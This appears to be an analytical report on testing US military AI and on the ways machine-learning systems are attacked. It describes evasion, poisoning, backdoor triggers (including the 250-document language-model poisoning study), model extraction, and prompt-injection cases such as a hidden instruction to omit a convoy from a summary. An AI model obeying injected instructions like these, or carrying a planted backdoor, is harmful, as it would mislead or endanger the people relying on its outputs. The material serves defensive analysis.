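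Performance in the field also matters more than repeated scores in a laboratory. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the department's agency for high-risk research, developed air combat software that easily beat a human pilot in a simulator. DARPA then put the software in a real aircraft with a test pilot on board who could switch it off. Josh Wallin of the think tank CNAS said at the event where Shanahan spoke that many of the unusual manoeuvres that had impressed the developers led the test pilots to switch the software off. Repeating the simulated fights would not have revealed this problem. Wallin concluded that developers should involve operators early.

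The case is a good argument for realistic trials, but field trials vary too. If a new version of the software flies better than the last one, the developers still have to find out whether the improvement came from the software or the weather. They can rarely tell from a handful of flights if retraining also changes the software in unintended ways.

### The "black box" claim

The Board also expected the research to help with the "black box" problem. The National Academies' committee pointed out that most trained models are already deterministic, meaning that the same input goes through the same calculations. Yet researchers have little theory of how such models behave when the input is noisy or corrupted, and the models often fail in counter-intuitive ways. Engineers could already repeat these models' outputs, apart from small rounding effects, but still could not explain them.

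Repeatable behaviour makes a model's errors easier to diagnose. If a vehicle-detection model labels a hay bale as a truck, an engineer can erase the tyre tracks beside it from the image, run the model again and see whether the label disappears. If scores varied from run to run, she would have to run both images many times to tell whether the tracks had affected the label.

She can also retrain the model several times to narrow down the cause. If nine out of ten builds mistake the bale for a truck, the cause is probably in the training images or the training procedure, and she might look for mislabelled bales. If only one build makes the mistake, it probably came from the random choices in that training run.

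Either way, the engineer has explained one mistake but still cannot say how the model recognises trucks in general, so the Board was right only in a limited sense.

The Board also worried that people distrust systems they don't understand. Under the 2024 manual, testers assess whether people can interpret a model's decisions and whether users can predict what the system will do. Consistent behaviour could help users predict a system even when nobody can explain it, because a crew can learn how it usually behaves, including its usual errors. An update that changes this behaviour would make some of what the crew has learned obsolete, even if the average score improves.

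### What American test rules require

In 2023 the National Academies' committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and maintaining AI. It also found that there was no clear boundary between developmental and operational testing of AI, and that the operational test office had issued no formal guidance for the whole department. The committee based these findings largely on briefings from test officials, so they are informed judgements rather than measurements. It added that the Air Force was no further behind than most other government organisations.

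The department has since filled the gap in formal guidance with the operational-test manual, which took effect on 9 December 2024. Its rules reflect most of the concerns in the argument for reproducibility. Testers must consider that the same training data may produce different models in different training runs. Their plans must state when and how often developers retrain a model, and must track changes through numbered versions of the data and the model. Programme managers must define in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding. Testers must also support ways to detect changes in the incoming data and to return to an earlier version if a new one performs badly.

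The manual is much less exact about variation between builds. It sets no minimum number of builds to train and no limit on how much they may differ, so a programme could comply just by discussing the problem in its test plan. It also allows developers to repeat training until a model meets the required figures. That is a reasonable way to get one good model, but the next build will tend to do worse, because the first was picked from several for its results.

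The procedures also have a narrow scope. They focus on supervised learning, in which a model such as a vehicle detector is trained on labelled examples. They exclude generative AI, including large language models, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The department intends to add both when test procedures for them mature.

In February 2025 the Department of Defense issued its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers tests during development. A guidebook has less force than a manual. Manuals set out what officials must do, and guidebooks show practitioners how to do it, according to slides about the department's test policy from CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre. In September 2025 the Department of Defense (2025) issued a guidebook for autonomous systems, which covers continuous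 testing and runtime assurance, meaning checks on a system while it operates. The office for developmental testing acknowledges on its web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that the necessary methods and tools "are still emerging".

### Fewer testers and faster updates

These rules depend on people to apply them, and the operational test office has lost many of its staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. It had employed 94 people, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth said that an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026)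 gives a starting figure of 126 civilian posts because it counts all authorised posts, including vacant ones. By September 2025 the office was back up to 45 positions.

The later figures come from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by the audit agency of Congress. The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. But the remaining staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, often outside their fields. GAO also found that halting a support contract had disrupted access to test data for about two months. The auditors warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but identified no case of this. In June 2026 the office was still analysing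 whether its workforce matched its workload.

The figures cover all kinds of weapons, so they do not show how much AI testing has suffered. But AI is demanding to test under the manual, because testers have to maintain secret test sets and track each model through its updates, which will be harder for an office with half its former staff.

The department's leaders, meanwhile, want much faster updates. Its AI strategy, issued on 9 January 2026 under its newer name, the Department of War (2026), aims to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Suppliers' ability to support this will be a primary criterion for purchases. The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate where they inhibit rapid fielding, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in a statute. In a speech about the strategy, Hegseth said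 that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

The board cannot waive the operational tests that the law requires for major weapons, but it may be able to waive many of the detailed AI requirements, because those are department policy. The strategy also directs the department's AI office to align all existing AI guidance with it, so the 2024 and 2025 rules may change.

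The strategy justifies speed on the grounds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but it estimates neither risk. The argument has some merit, since soldiers with an outdated model are also at risk, as Shanahan argued. But he warned in the same talk that fielding AI as fast as possible for fear of losing to China is risky, because troops would discover in battle that systems do not work as intended.

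A 30-day deadline leaves time to run a new model on stored test questions, but rarely enough for realistic trials. Officials would have to assume that much of the evidence about the previous model still applies to the new one. That assumption is especially doubtful for commercial language models, because a new release may differ from the last in its data, design and training. The operational-test manual also has no procedures for these models, yet one of the strategy's main projects, GenAI.mil, is meant to give three million military and civilian personnel access to them.

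The strategy relies instead on continuous experiments in the field, with feedback from operators within days. Operators work in real conditions, so their reports contain information that laboratory scores lack. An operator who sees the vehicle finder label a shed as a truck can report the mistake, but may never learn about the trucks it missed. To count those, somebody has to test the model on images whose correct labels are already known.

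## How machine-learning systems can be attacked

An enemy can make a vehicle detector fail without finding any mistake in its code. For example, a detector that relies on roads to recognize vehicles misses an enemy who parks on grass. This weakness is in the detector's weights, so there is no programming error to correct.

Flaws in ordinary software are easier to repair than flaws in a neural network. If a program crashes whenever a file name is too long, a programmer can find the line that should have checked the length, correct it and confirm that long names no longer cause a crash. A neural network that misidentifies trucks on grass has no such line to correct. Engineers can retrain it with pictures of trucks on grass, which should make the mistake rarer, but they can't show that it is gone.

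*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies these attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It notes that cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure, but nobody has such proofs for the widely used learning algorithms. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

AI systems also have the security flaws of the ordinary computers they run on. An intruder can steal a password and copy a model's weights without exploiting anything the model learned. NIST leaves such break-ins to traditional cybersecurity.

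### Accidents, attacks and camouflage

Drivers who park on grass without meaning to evade the detector also escape it, which is distribution shift without an attacker. An attacker exploits the same weakness but chooses the conditions. Suppose each of 20 paint schemes has an independent 5% chance of defeating the detector. A truck with a randomly chosen scheme escapes 5% of the time. An enemy who can try all 20 on a copy of the detector has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.95²⁰), and can then paint every truck that way. A tester's 5% error rate, though correct for randomly chosen paint, would therefore be of little use in predicting how often this enemy's trucks escape.

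Traditional camouflage, such as a net over a truck, hides the truck from people and probably from a detector too, whatever the detector has learned. An attack on a model can hide the truck from the detector while leaving it plainly visible to anyone who looks at the image.

A story in Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* shows how these categories overlap. Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes a system for detecting people that DARPA developed in its Squad X programme. The DARPA team trained it with US Marines for six days, Business Insider reports. Marines then worked out how to beat it in a day, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. The system stood in the middle of a traffic circle, and eight Marines tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres and two crossed under a cardboard box, giggling,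 according to HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*. Another held branches and posed as a tree. The system detected none of the eight, according to Inquirer Technology's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes*.

The branches are traditional camouflage, though a guard might notice them moving. The somersaults exploit a learned weakness. The developers had trained the system on people walking, so it missed two Marines whom any person would have seen. This was also a distribution shift, which the Marines produced on purpose but a passing gymnast could have caused by accident. The box falls between these two cases. It hid the men from human eyes as well, but a guard would have been suspicious of a box crossing the road with laughter coming from inside. A program that only detects human shapes can't recognize that as suspicious.

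The anecdote comes from a source the book's excerpt calls "Phil", with no published images or scores. It is still a plausible example of how little equipment an attack can require. The developers could add somersaults and boxes to the training data, but the Marines could then try a different tactic.

### What attackers want and what they need

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks partly by aim. An attacker may want to make a system unusable, make it give wrong answers or extract secrets from it. With generative AI, an attacker may also want to bypass the owner's restrictions on what the system will produce. Attackers also differ in what they know. One with white-box access can see the model's internals, including its weights, while one with black-box access can only observe its outputs. Many real attackers would fall between the two. Researchers often assume white-box access, even where it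 is unlikely, to test how a model performs in the worst case.

| Attack | What the attacker wants | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A wrong output from a finished model | Control over what the model sees, and usually some knowledge of the model or a chance to test it |
| Poisoning | A faulty model | Control over some of the training data |
| Backdoor | A model that misbehaves only when a trigger is present | Control over training data, code or weights, and later a way to show the model the trigger |
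| Extraction | A copy of the model, or facts about its training data | Usually just the ability to send it inputs and see the outputs |
| Prompt injection | A language model that follows the attacker's instructions | Control over some of the text it reads |

### Evasion

In the usual mathematical version of evasion, the attacker starts with an image x whose correct answer is y, and looks for a change δ that does the following:

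maximise L(f(x + δ; w), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Training adjusts the weights w to reduce the loss L, whereas the attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to increase L. The size of the change, ‖δ‖, can be at most ε, which researchers often set so low that a person would hardly notice the difference. A common measure of size is the largest change to any single pixel.

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the results and reports a truck if the total is above 0. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, half the weights are 0.01 and half are −0.01, and a picture of a truck scores 1.5. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most 0.02 lowers the score most by darkening every pixel that has a positive weight and brightening every pixel that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. Together,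 the 10,000 changes lower it by 2, from 1.5 to −0.5, and the classifier no longer reports a truck.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because most of the changes cancel out. If each pixel becomes lighter or darker by 0.02 at random, the score typically moves by 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth as far as the attacker moved it. A detector can therefore do very well in tests with randomly noisy images and still fail against an attacker who chooses how each pixel changes.

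In a neural network, the effect of a pixel depends on the rest of the image, but an attacker who has the weights can use calculus to find which small changes to the image would raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method makes these changes in one step. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the total change back within a set limit.

Keeping a model's weights secret gives only limited protection. An attacker with black-box access can submit slightly different images and use the model's answers to find changes that mislead it. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, design an attack against it, and use the same attack on the target model. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to make similar distinctions.

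Attackers outside the laboratory often use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The researchers found 100 evasion attempts among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Few of these tricks would stay within a limit on pixel changes. The formula is useful for comparing models, but a real enemy does not have to keep the change small.

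Adversarial training is the main defence. At each step, the training program attacks its own images and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered versions. In symbols, it looks for the weights w that

minimise the average of [the maximum of L(f(x + δ; w), y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

The repeated attacks make training require a lot of computation, and the finished model usually does worse on unaltered images. Developers measure the benefit as robust accuracy, the share of cases that a model still gets right under a specified attack. If the detector finds 920 of 1,000 vehicles in the original images and 550 after an attack, its robust accuracy is 55%. This figure applies only to the attack tested, at the ε used, and doesn't show how the detector would perform against other attacks, such as one using cardboard boxes.

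Some defences come with proofs. In randomised smoothing, the defender adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the model's most frequent answer. For some images, the defender can prove that no change below a certain size would alter the answer. Formal verification analyses the network's calculations directly, but requires too much computation for large networks. Both kinds of proof cover only changes within the stated limit. Most defences have no proof at all, and researchers have defeated many of them with adaptive attacks, which they design with knowledge of the defence.

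### Poisoning and backdoors

In a poisoning attack, attackers corrupt data before the model learns from it. Some want to do general damage. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, which was continually updated from incoming mail. Others want to cause one narrow error, such as making a detector mistake a particular kind of truck for a bus. Developers can usually notice general damage because the model's accuracy drops, but a narrow error may hardly affect overall accuracy.

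A backdoor is even harder to notice. Suppose an attacker adds a small yellow square to some training images of trucks and labels those trucks as buses. The model learns to associate the square with the label "bus", just as it learned to associate roads with "truck" in the earlier example. It then recognises ordinary trucks but labels any truck with a yellow square as a bus. The test images contain no yellow squares, so the model passes its test. The attacker can later disguise his own trucks by painting yellow squares on them. A supplier could also put a backdoor directly into the weights of a model it sells. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived when a customer trained the model further.

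Defenders can remove suspicious examples from the training data or search the finished model for a trigger. Cleaning the data works best when the attacker has poisoned a large share of it. Searches for triggers generally assume a fixed pattern like the yellow square, and one method of inspecting models involves training thousands of others for comparison. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor trigger like the yellow square is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data like the shape of the cab.

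Reproducible training would help against a dishonest supplier. A buyer who had the supplier's data, code and settings could retrain the model and compare the weights. If training always gave the same result, any difference would be a sign of tampering. In practice, random choices and rounding create differences even without tampering, and Vassilev and colleagues note that this randomness makes it harder to verify how a supplier trained a model. Even perfectly reproducible training would not expose poisoned data, because the buyer's model would learn the same backdoor.

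### The 250-document experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents could be enough to poison a large language model. The researchers came from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker had to control a percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%, which made large language models seem hard to poison because they learn from so much text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of typical length.

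The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They normally used about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination with three random seeds, which made 72 models in all.

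The planted behaviour, writing gibberish after a trigger phrase, was harmless. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers then gave the models 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) of what they wrote. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

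With 250 documents, the smallest model was the last to show the effect, and its perplexity rose only about half as much as that of the others, according to a chart in Anthropic's account of the study. With 500 documents, the four models' curves largely overlap.

Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, in which developers further train an existing model on a smaller set of examples. In this more serious attack, they planted a trigger that made a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

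The main experiment does not show that the backdoor would survive the further training that language models get before release. In a related test, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The study also does not show that 250 documents would suffice for models with more than 13 billion weights, or that so few documents in the initial training could plant a complicated behaviour. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, but an outside attacker would have to get them there, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, told its defence readers that attackers need only post 250 documents online to plant a backdoor in a model "of any size", which is more than the experiment supports.

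The finding still weakens the hope that a growing amount of clean text would dilute the poisoned text. Cleaning the data also works worst in this situation, because the poisoned share is tiny. This matters to the Department of Defense because the commercial models it offers through GenAI.mil learn partly from public text.

### Extracting a model or its training data

An attacker who can query a model may be able to copy it by sending many inputs, recording the outputs and training a second model to reproduce them. The attacker generally can't recover the exact weights, though researchers have recovered one layer of the weights of commercial language models from their outputs. A close imitation may still be good enough to use or to help design evasion attacks.

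Other attackers want the training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether the developers trained the model on a particular example. A simple method uses the fact that training reduces the loss on the examples in the training set. The attacker guesses that x was among them if

L(f(x; w), y) < τ

where the threshold τ is the average loss on the training examples. If that average is 0.3 and an aerial photograph of a certain airfield has a loss of 0.05, the photograph was probably in the training set. The guess can be wrong, since some unfamiliar images are simply easy. With model inversion, an attacker can reconstruct a typical example of a class, though not an actual training image. Language models sometimes leak more directly. Given the start of a passage they have memorised, they may continue it word for word, including names and telephone numbers.

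Differential privacy is the strongest defence for training data. The developers add carefully measured noise during training so that no single record can have much influence on the result. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results of the training procedure M,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here ε is a limit on privacy loss and is unrelated to the ε in evasion. If ε is 1, adding or removing a record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. More noise gives a smaller ε but usually a less accurate model, so organisations often accept large values. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of the 2020 US census, which used 19.61. That value allows a factor of about 330 million, so the formal guarantee is very weak, although the real leakage may be far smaller. They recommend that developers also attack their own models to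 measure the leakage.

Differential privacy protects individual records, not the model itself. It has also failed in tests to hide general facts about the data, such as the share that came from a certain group. To prevent copying of the model, owners can limit the number of queries or watch for suspicious ones, but a determined and well-funded attacker can get around both.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives its owner's instructions, the user's question and any documents it reads as one stream of text. Prompt injection exploits this. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types something that overrides the owner's instructions, often to get an answer the owner has tried to block. In the indirect form, a third party puts instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will read later.

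Suppose an intelligence officer uses a language model to summarise foreign news. One article contains an instruction, invisible on the page, to leave a certain convoy out of any summary. The officer gets a fluent summary that omits the convoy. The attacker needed no access to the model and never sent it a query. If the model is an agent, an injected instruction can do more damage. Vassilev and colleagues describe an email containing instructions for an assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's address book.

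Programmers have dealt with a similar problem in databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for a name, for example, and a badly written program runs it. The fix is to send the command and the name separately, so that the database never treats the name as a command. The NCSC, the British government's cyber security centre, warned in December 2025 that language models have no equivalent fix. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes its explanation that a model makes no distinction between data and instructions because it only predicts the next token.

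Developers can train a model to give more weight to its owner's instructions than to text in a document, mark untrusted text as untrusted, or use a second model to look for injected commands. These measures make a successful attack less likely but do not rule it out. The NCSC therefore advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a permanent risk and to limit what a model could do if an attack succeeds. For example, they could deny an agent access to secret files or require a person to approve its messages. Such limits make the agent less useful. The Record reports that one proposed safeguard would, by its author's own admission, "massively limit" what agents can do. Restricting an agent's actions also does not protect the intelligence officer, because that attack only requires the model to leave the convoy out of a summary.

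## How attacks on defence AI would differ from attacks on commercial AI

Attackers have repeatedly hit commercial learning systems, such as Gmail's spam filter and ID.me's face checks. Military systems have different enemies and work in different places, so a defence planner can't assume that the same attacks will work equally well on them. For example, a thief can test a bank's fraud-detection model by trying a card payment and seeing within seconds whether it is blocked. An army that wants to hide its trucks from the detector on an enemy drone can't test its camouflage paint so easily, but it can shoot down the drone and recover the detector.

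A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The table compares typical threat models for commercial and defence systems.

| | Commercial system | Defence system | Who gains from the difference | How well supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim and resources | Profit from many small successes | One success at the right moment, paid for by a state | Attacker | Well for intent, from military writing; poorly for ability |
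| Access to the model | Any customer can send inputs | Outsiders normally can't | Defender | Expert judgement |
| Feedback | Immediate and clear | Slow and ambiguous | Defender | Reasoning |
| Physical limits | Often none, because inputs are digital | Range, angle, weather, several sensors | Defender | Sound in principle; the size of the effect needs field tests |
| Timing | Attackers use a method at once | Attackers can save it for a battle | Attacker | Reasoning |
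| Speed of repair | The owner updates one central system | The owner must retest and update many machines | Attacker | Test rules and officials' accounts |
| Disclosure of flaws | Outsiders find and publish many | Owners keep them secret | Both | Officials confirm the secrecy; nobody has measured its effect |
| Cost of an error | Usually money, often recoverable | Possibly lives or a battle | Attacker, because a success is worth more | Clear in principle |

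Access is especially important because it affects several of the other rows. An attacker with a copy of the model gets immediate feedback and can check in a laboratory how a paint scheme looks from different angles.

### Attacks that need the model

The best argument that defence systems are harder to attack is that outsiders can't reach them. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), the chapter on attacks in the Air Force study, supports this view. The committee found that existing research considered attacks that need unimpeded access to a model. It thought such attacks were unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems, which have conventional security measures. It also thought that ordinary cyberattacks on the surrounding software and networks might be a larger risk than attacks aimed at the model. An intruder who can change a detector's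 output directly doesn't need to fool the model with painted patterns.

The finding is too sweeping a description of the research, since many of the attacks that Vassilev and colleagues describe require only access to a model's answers. Some of the security was also not yet in place in 2023. The department had adopted a policy called zero trust, under which users, devices and programs must keep proving their identity even inside the network. But it was applying the policy only to its general business systems, so the committee recommended that the Air Force extend it to all its AI.

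The National Academies committee also noted that an enemy without access to a military system can still attack it by practising on a substitute model or changing the scene in front of the camera. The committee had little confidence in existing defences against such attacks. Researchers had designed those defences to stop known attacks and tested them on standard datasets that did not resemble military operations.

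### What 10,000 trials would cost

An attacker without the model's weights has to learn by trying inputs, so the difficulty of an attack depends heavily on how hard each trial is to run. If an attack needs 10,000 trial inputs, a public image-recognition service that accepts ten images a second would process them in under 17 minutes.

A fraud filter is more expensive to test, because every trial is an attempted payment. If the bank blocks each card after two suspicious payments, the thief needs 5,000 stolen cards, which cost $50,000 at $10 each. But he learns each time whether the payment went through, and he keeps the proceeds if it did.

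To test a target recogniser in use, an army has to show a real object to an enemy sensor. If it can arrange for enemy drones to pass over five painted trucks a day, 10,000 trials will take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. Many recent attacks need fewer than 1,000 trials, but even 1,000 would take 200 days. The enemy might retrain the recogniser several times in that period, which would make the early results outdated.

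The army also learns much less from each trial. An image service may return a confidence score, so the attacker can see that a small change has lowered it from 0.91 to 0.90. The army sees only whether the drone attacks. If it doesn't attack a painted truck, the paint may have worked, or the drone may have had no bombs left.

Suppose that enemy drones attack 60% of the ordinary trucks they pass over, and that a new paint scheme reduces this to 30%. The army doesn't know these rates and tries to estimate them from n trucks of each kind. The standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is

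√(0.6 × 0.4/n + 0.3 × 0.7/n) = √(0.45/n)

With five trucks of each kind, the standard error is 0.30, as large as the difference the army is trying to detect. With 20 of each, it is 0.15, and the army has a reasonable chance of telling a real effect from luck. Testing one paint scheme this way exposes 40 trucks over eight days, and the army can expect the enemy to attack 18 of them. The rates are invented, but any plausible ones would make a search through thousands of small changes hopeless.

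An army would more likely try a few bold changes, as the Marines did with their cardboard box, though they had DARPA's system there to test against. An army could also risk dummies instead of real trucks. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a Chinese company that advertises full-size inflatable decoy radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts.

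### Distance and extra sensors

A thief trying to get past a bank's fraud filter controls exactly what the filter receives, because a payment is a digital record. An army trying to fool a drone can paint a pattern on its truck, but it can't control how that pattern appears in the drone's images. Suppose the drone's camera records a strip of ground 50 metres wide from 100 metres away, in an image 1,000 pixels across. Each pixel covers 5 centimetres, so a painted square 10 centimetres wide is two pixels across. From two kilometres away, each pixel covers a metre, and the square blends into the colour of the truck around it. Changes of angle, shadow, rain and mud can also spoil the pattern.

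Whether a second sensor helps the defender depends on how the system combines the two. Suppose the army has a 50% chance of fooling the camera and an independent 50% chance of fooling a heat sensor. If the system reports a truck whenever either sensor finds one, the army has to fool both, and succeeds 25% of the time. If the system requires both sensors to agree, fooling either one is enough, and the army succeeds 75% of the time. Designers often want agreement to reduce false alarms, but here it would make hiding easier.

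Armies can also make much larger changes than most laboratory attacks allow. Defense One reports that Chinese companies sell camouflage that they claim hides a vehicle from radar, infrared sensors and cameras. Only field tests can establish how well such products work against a trained model.

### Captured equipment

A bank keeps its fraud filter on its own computers or a trusted supplier's, but a military with an onboard target recogniser has to send the model into enemy territory on a drone that the enemy is trying to shoot down. If the enemy recovers the computer and gets the model running, they can test those 10,000 images in 17 minutes. If they extract the weights, they can use white-box attacks and may need far fewer trials. What they learn applies to every drone that carries the same model.

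Capture is the main weakness in the argument that restricted access protects military AI. The defender can encrypt the model's weights or program the drone's computer to erase them after a crash, but a skilled enemy with plenty of time may still defeat these measures. The defender can also keep the model on a distant server, but the drone then needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam. Retraining the model after a loss may not be enough, because attacks developed on the captured copy may also work on the new one.

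The National Academies committee suggested "battle reserve" models but did not elaborate. Armed forces already keep some radar settings unused until a war so that enemies can't study them. Keeping a model in reserve would prevent the enemy from testing attacks on it in peacetime. However, the crews who had to use it would have little experience with it, and the protection would weaken once the enemy captured a working copy.

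The US Military Academy at West Point and the company Concurrent Technologies are building a tool that tries to steal models, according to ExecutiveBiz, a trade publication. They want to learn which designs and training methods are most vulnerable to theft and privacy leaks, and whether defences such as differential privacy help. The announcement contains no results.

### Suppliers and staged training data

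A state can also interfere before a system enters service. Developers of military AI may use open-source software and public datasets, and the National Academies committee warned that an adversary could contribute faulty components or know of undisclosed flaws. Commercial developers use many of the same components, but an intelligence service can spend years getting an agent hired by a supplier, which few criminals would find worth the money.

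Retraining during a war gives the enemy another way to attack, because the enemy controls much of what the drones see. Suppose the enemy paints yellow squares on buses for several months. The drones photograph the buses, and the analysts correctly label them as buses. A detector retrained on these images may learn that a yellow square means "bus". If the enemy then paints yellow squares on its trucks, the detector may then mistake them for buses. This attack requires no access to the defender's computers, and a check of the labels would find no mistakes.

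The committee described backdoor attacks that included some that leave the labels correct. It is unknown how many buses an army would need for one. Souly and colleagues' experiment used 250 documents, but these were text for language models, and the figure can't be converted into a number of images for a vehicle detector.

The committee noted that keeping training data away from operational networks would reduce such risks but hinder rapid updates. The more a military retrains on data from the field, as Casterline expected, the more influence the enemy has over what its models learn. Checking new images carefully would help but would take up some of the time that rapid retraining is supposed to save.

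### Saved attacks, slow repairs and secrecy

A thief who finds a way past a bank's fraud filter has good reason to use it immediately, before the bank changes the filter. A state that finds a way to defeat another army's AI may prefer to keep it secret until an offensive begins. If either flaw takes three days to repair once noticed, the bank suffers three days of fraud and can recover some of the losses, but the battle might be over before the army repairs its system.

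Saved attacks can also expire. The defender might retrain the model for some other reason and remove the weakness without knowing it was there. The attacker can't easily check, since a test against the real system might reveal the method. An attacker could therefore start an offensive with an attack that no longer works, which is one reason to doubt that saved attacks are as valuable as they sound.

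Militaries are generally slower to repair a model than companies that run one on a central server. The owner of a drone fleet has to retrain the detector, test it and install it on every aircraft. DARPA's research guide for its latest AI security programme, *AI Forge*, calls periodic retraining "often too slow" for rapidly changing threats. New kinds of defence may take even longer. Jacob Martinez of an Air Force cyber test squadron told a 2022 workshop that the department usually took two to three years to accept, fund and explore a new concept, according to the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023). That was his impression, not a measured average, and the department aims to move much faster under its 2026 strategy.

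Secrecy helps both defenders and attackers. At the same workshop, Jane Pinelis of the department's AI office said the office did not share its test data with industry and did not want some of its tools widely advertised. As with the withdrawn test reports, this secrecy keeps useful information from enemies, but also from outside researchers who might have found flaws.

All these differences matter more because the consequences of an error can be worse. Banks expect to miss some fraud and can refund the victims, but a military can't undo a strike on a bus that its detector mistook for a tank. It can have a person check each target, but an operator who has seen the detector identify a thousand trucks correctly may not check the next detection closely. The National Academies committee found that researchers did not yet understand well how attacks affect people and AI working together.

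### Commercial language models on a military network

The differences are much smaller when a military buys the same language models as everyone else. The Department of Defense announced GenAI.mil, its platform for such models, in December 2025, with Google's Gemini as the first. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* reports that the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government on 31 August 2026. All three are approved for sensitive but unclassified data. The department intends ChatGPT Mil for planning, policy, logistics and administration, so its typical use is office work, such as filling in travel forms, rather than targeting.

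In *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, Kelley (2026) reported almost 1.7 million users at the beginning of July. By the time the department added ChatGPT to the platform, more than 1.7 million of its three million personnel had used GenAI.mil, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. This figure counts everyone who has used the platform at least once, and doesn't show how many rely on it.

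An attacker who can't log in to GenAI.mil can subscribe to the public version of ChatGPT or Grok and practise on that. If he can send one prompt every five seconds, 10,000 trials take about 14 hours, and he can read every answer. The military versions may have different filters or additional training, so an attack that works on the public version could fail on the military one. But he still has a similar model to practise on, which an army facing an unfamiliar target recogniser would have to capture or build. Range, angle and weather don't affect his attack, because the input is text.

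The attacker still has to get his text in front of the military model, most likely through indirect prompt injection. Staff upload outside documents, and some web content also gets in. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports complaints from service members that the platform included cached Google search results by default. A source told DefenseScoop that ChatGPT Mil has an "Offline Search capability" that provides citations and can be refreshed with new information. Storing copies of web pages keeps the model off the live internet, but a hidden instruction in a page would be copied too.

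With so many users, an attack doesn't have to work often. Suppose an instruction hidden in a document succeeds once in every 1,000 attempts. If 10,000 people, fewer than 1% of the platform's users, ask for a summary of that document, the attacker can expect about ten successes. A failed attempt might expose the attack if the model repeats the instruction in its summary, but many users would see nothing unusual.

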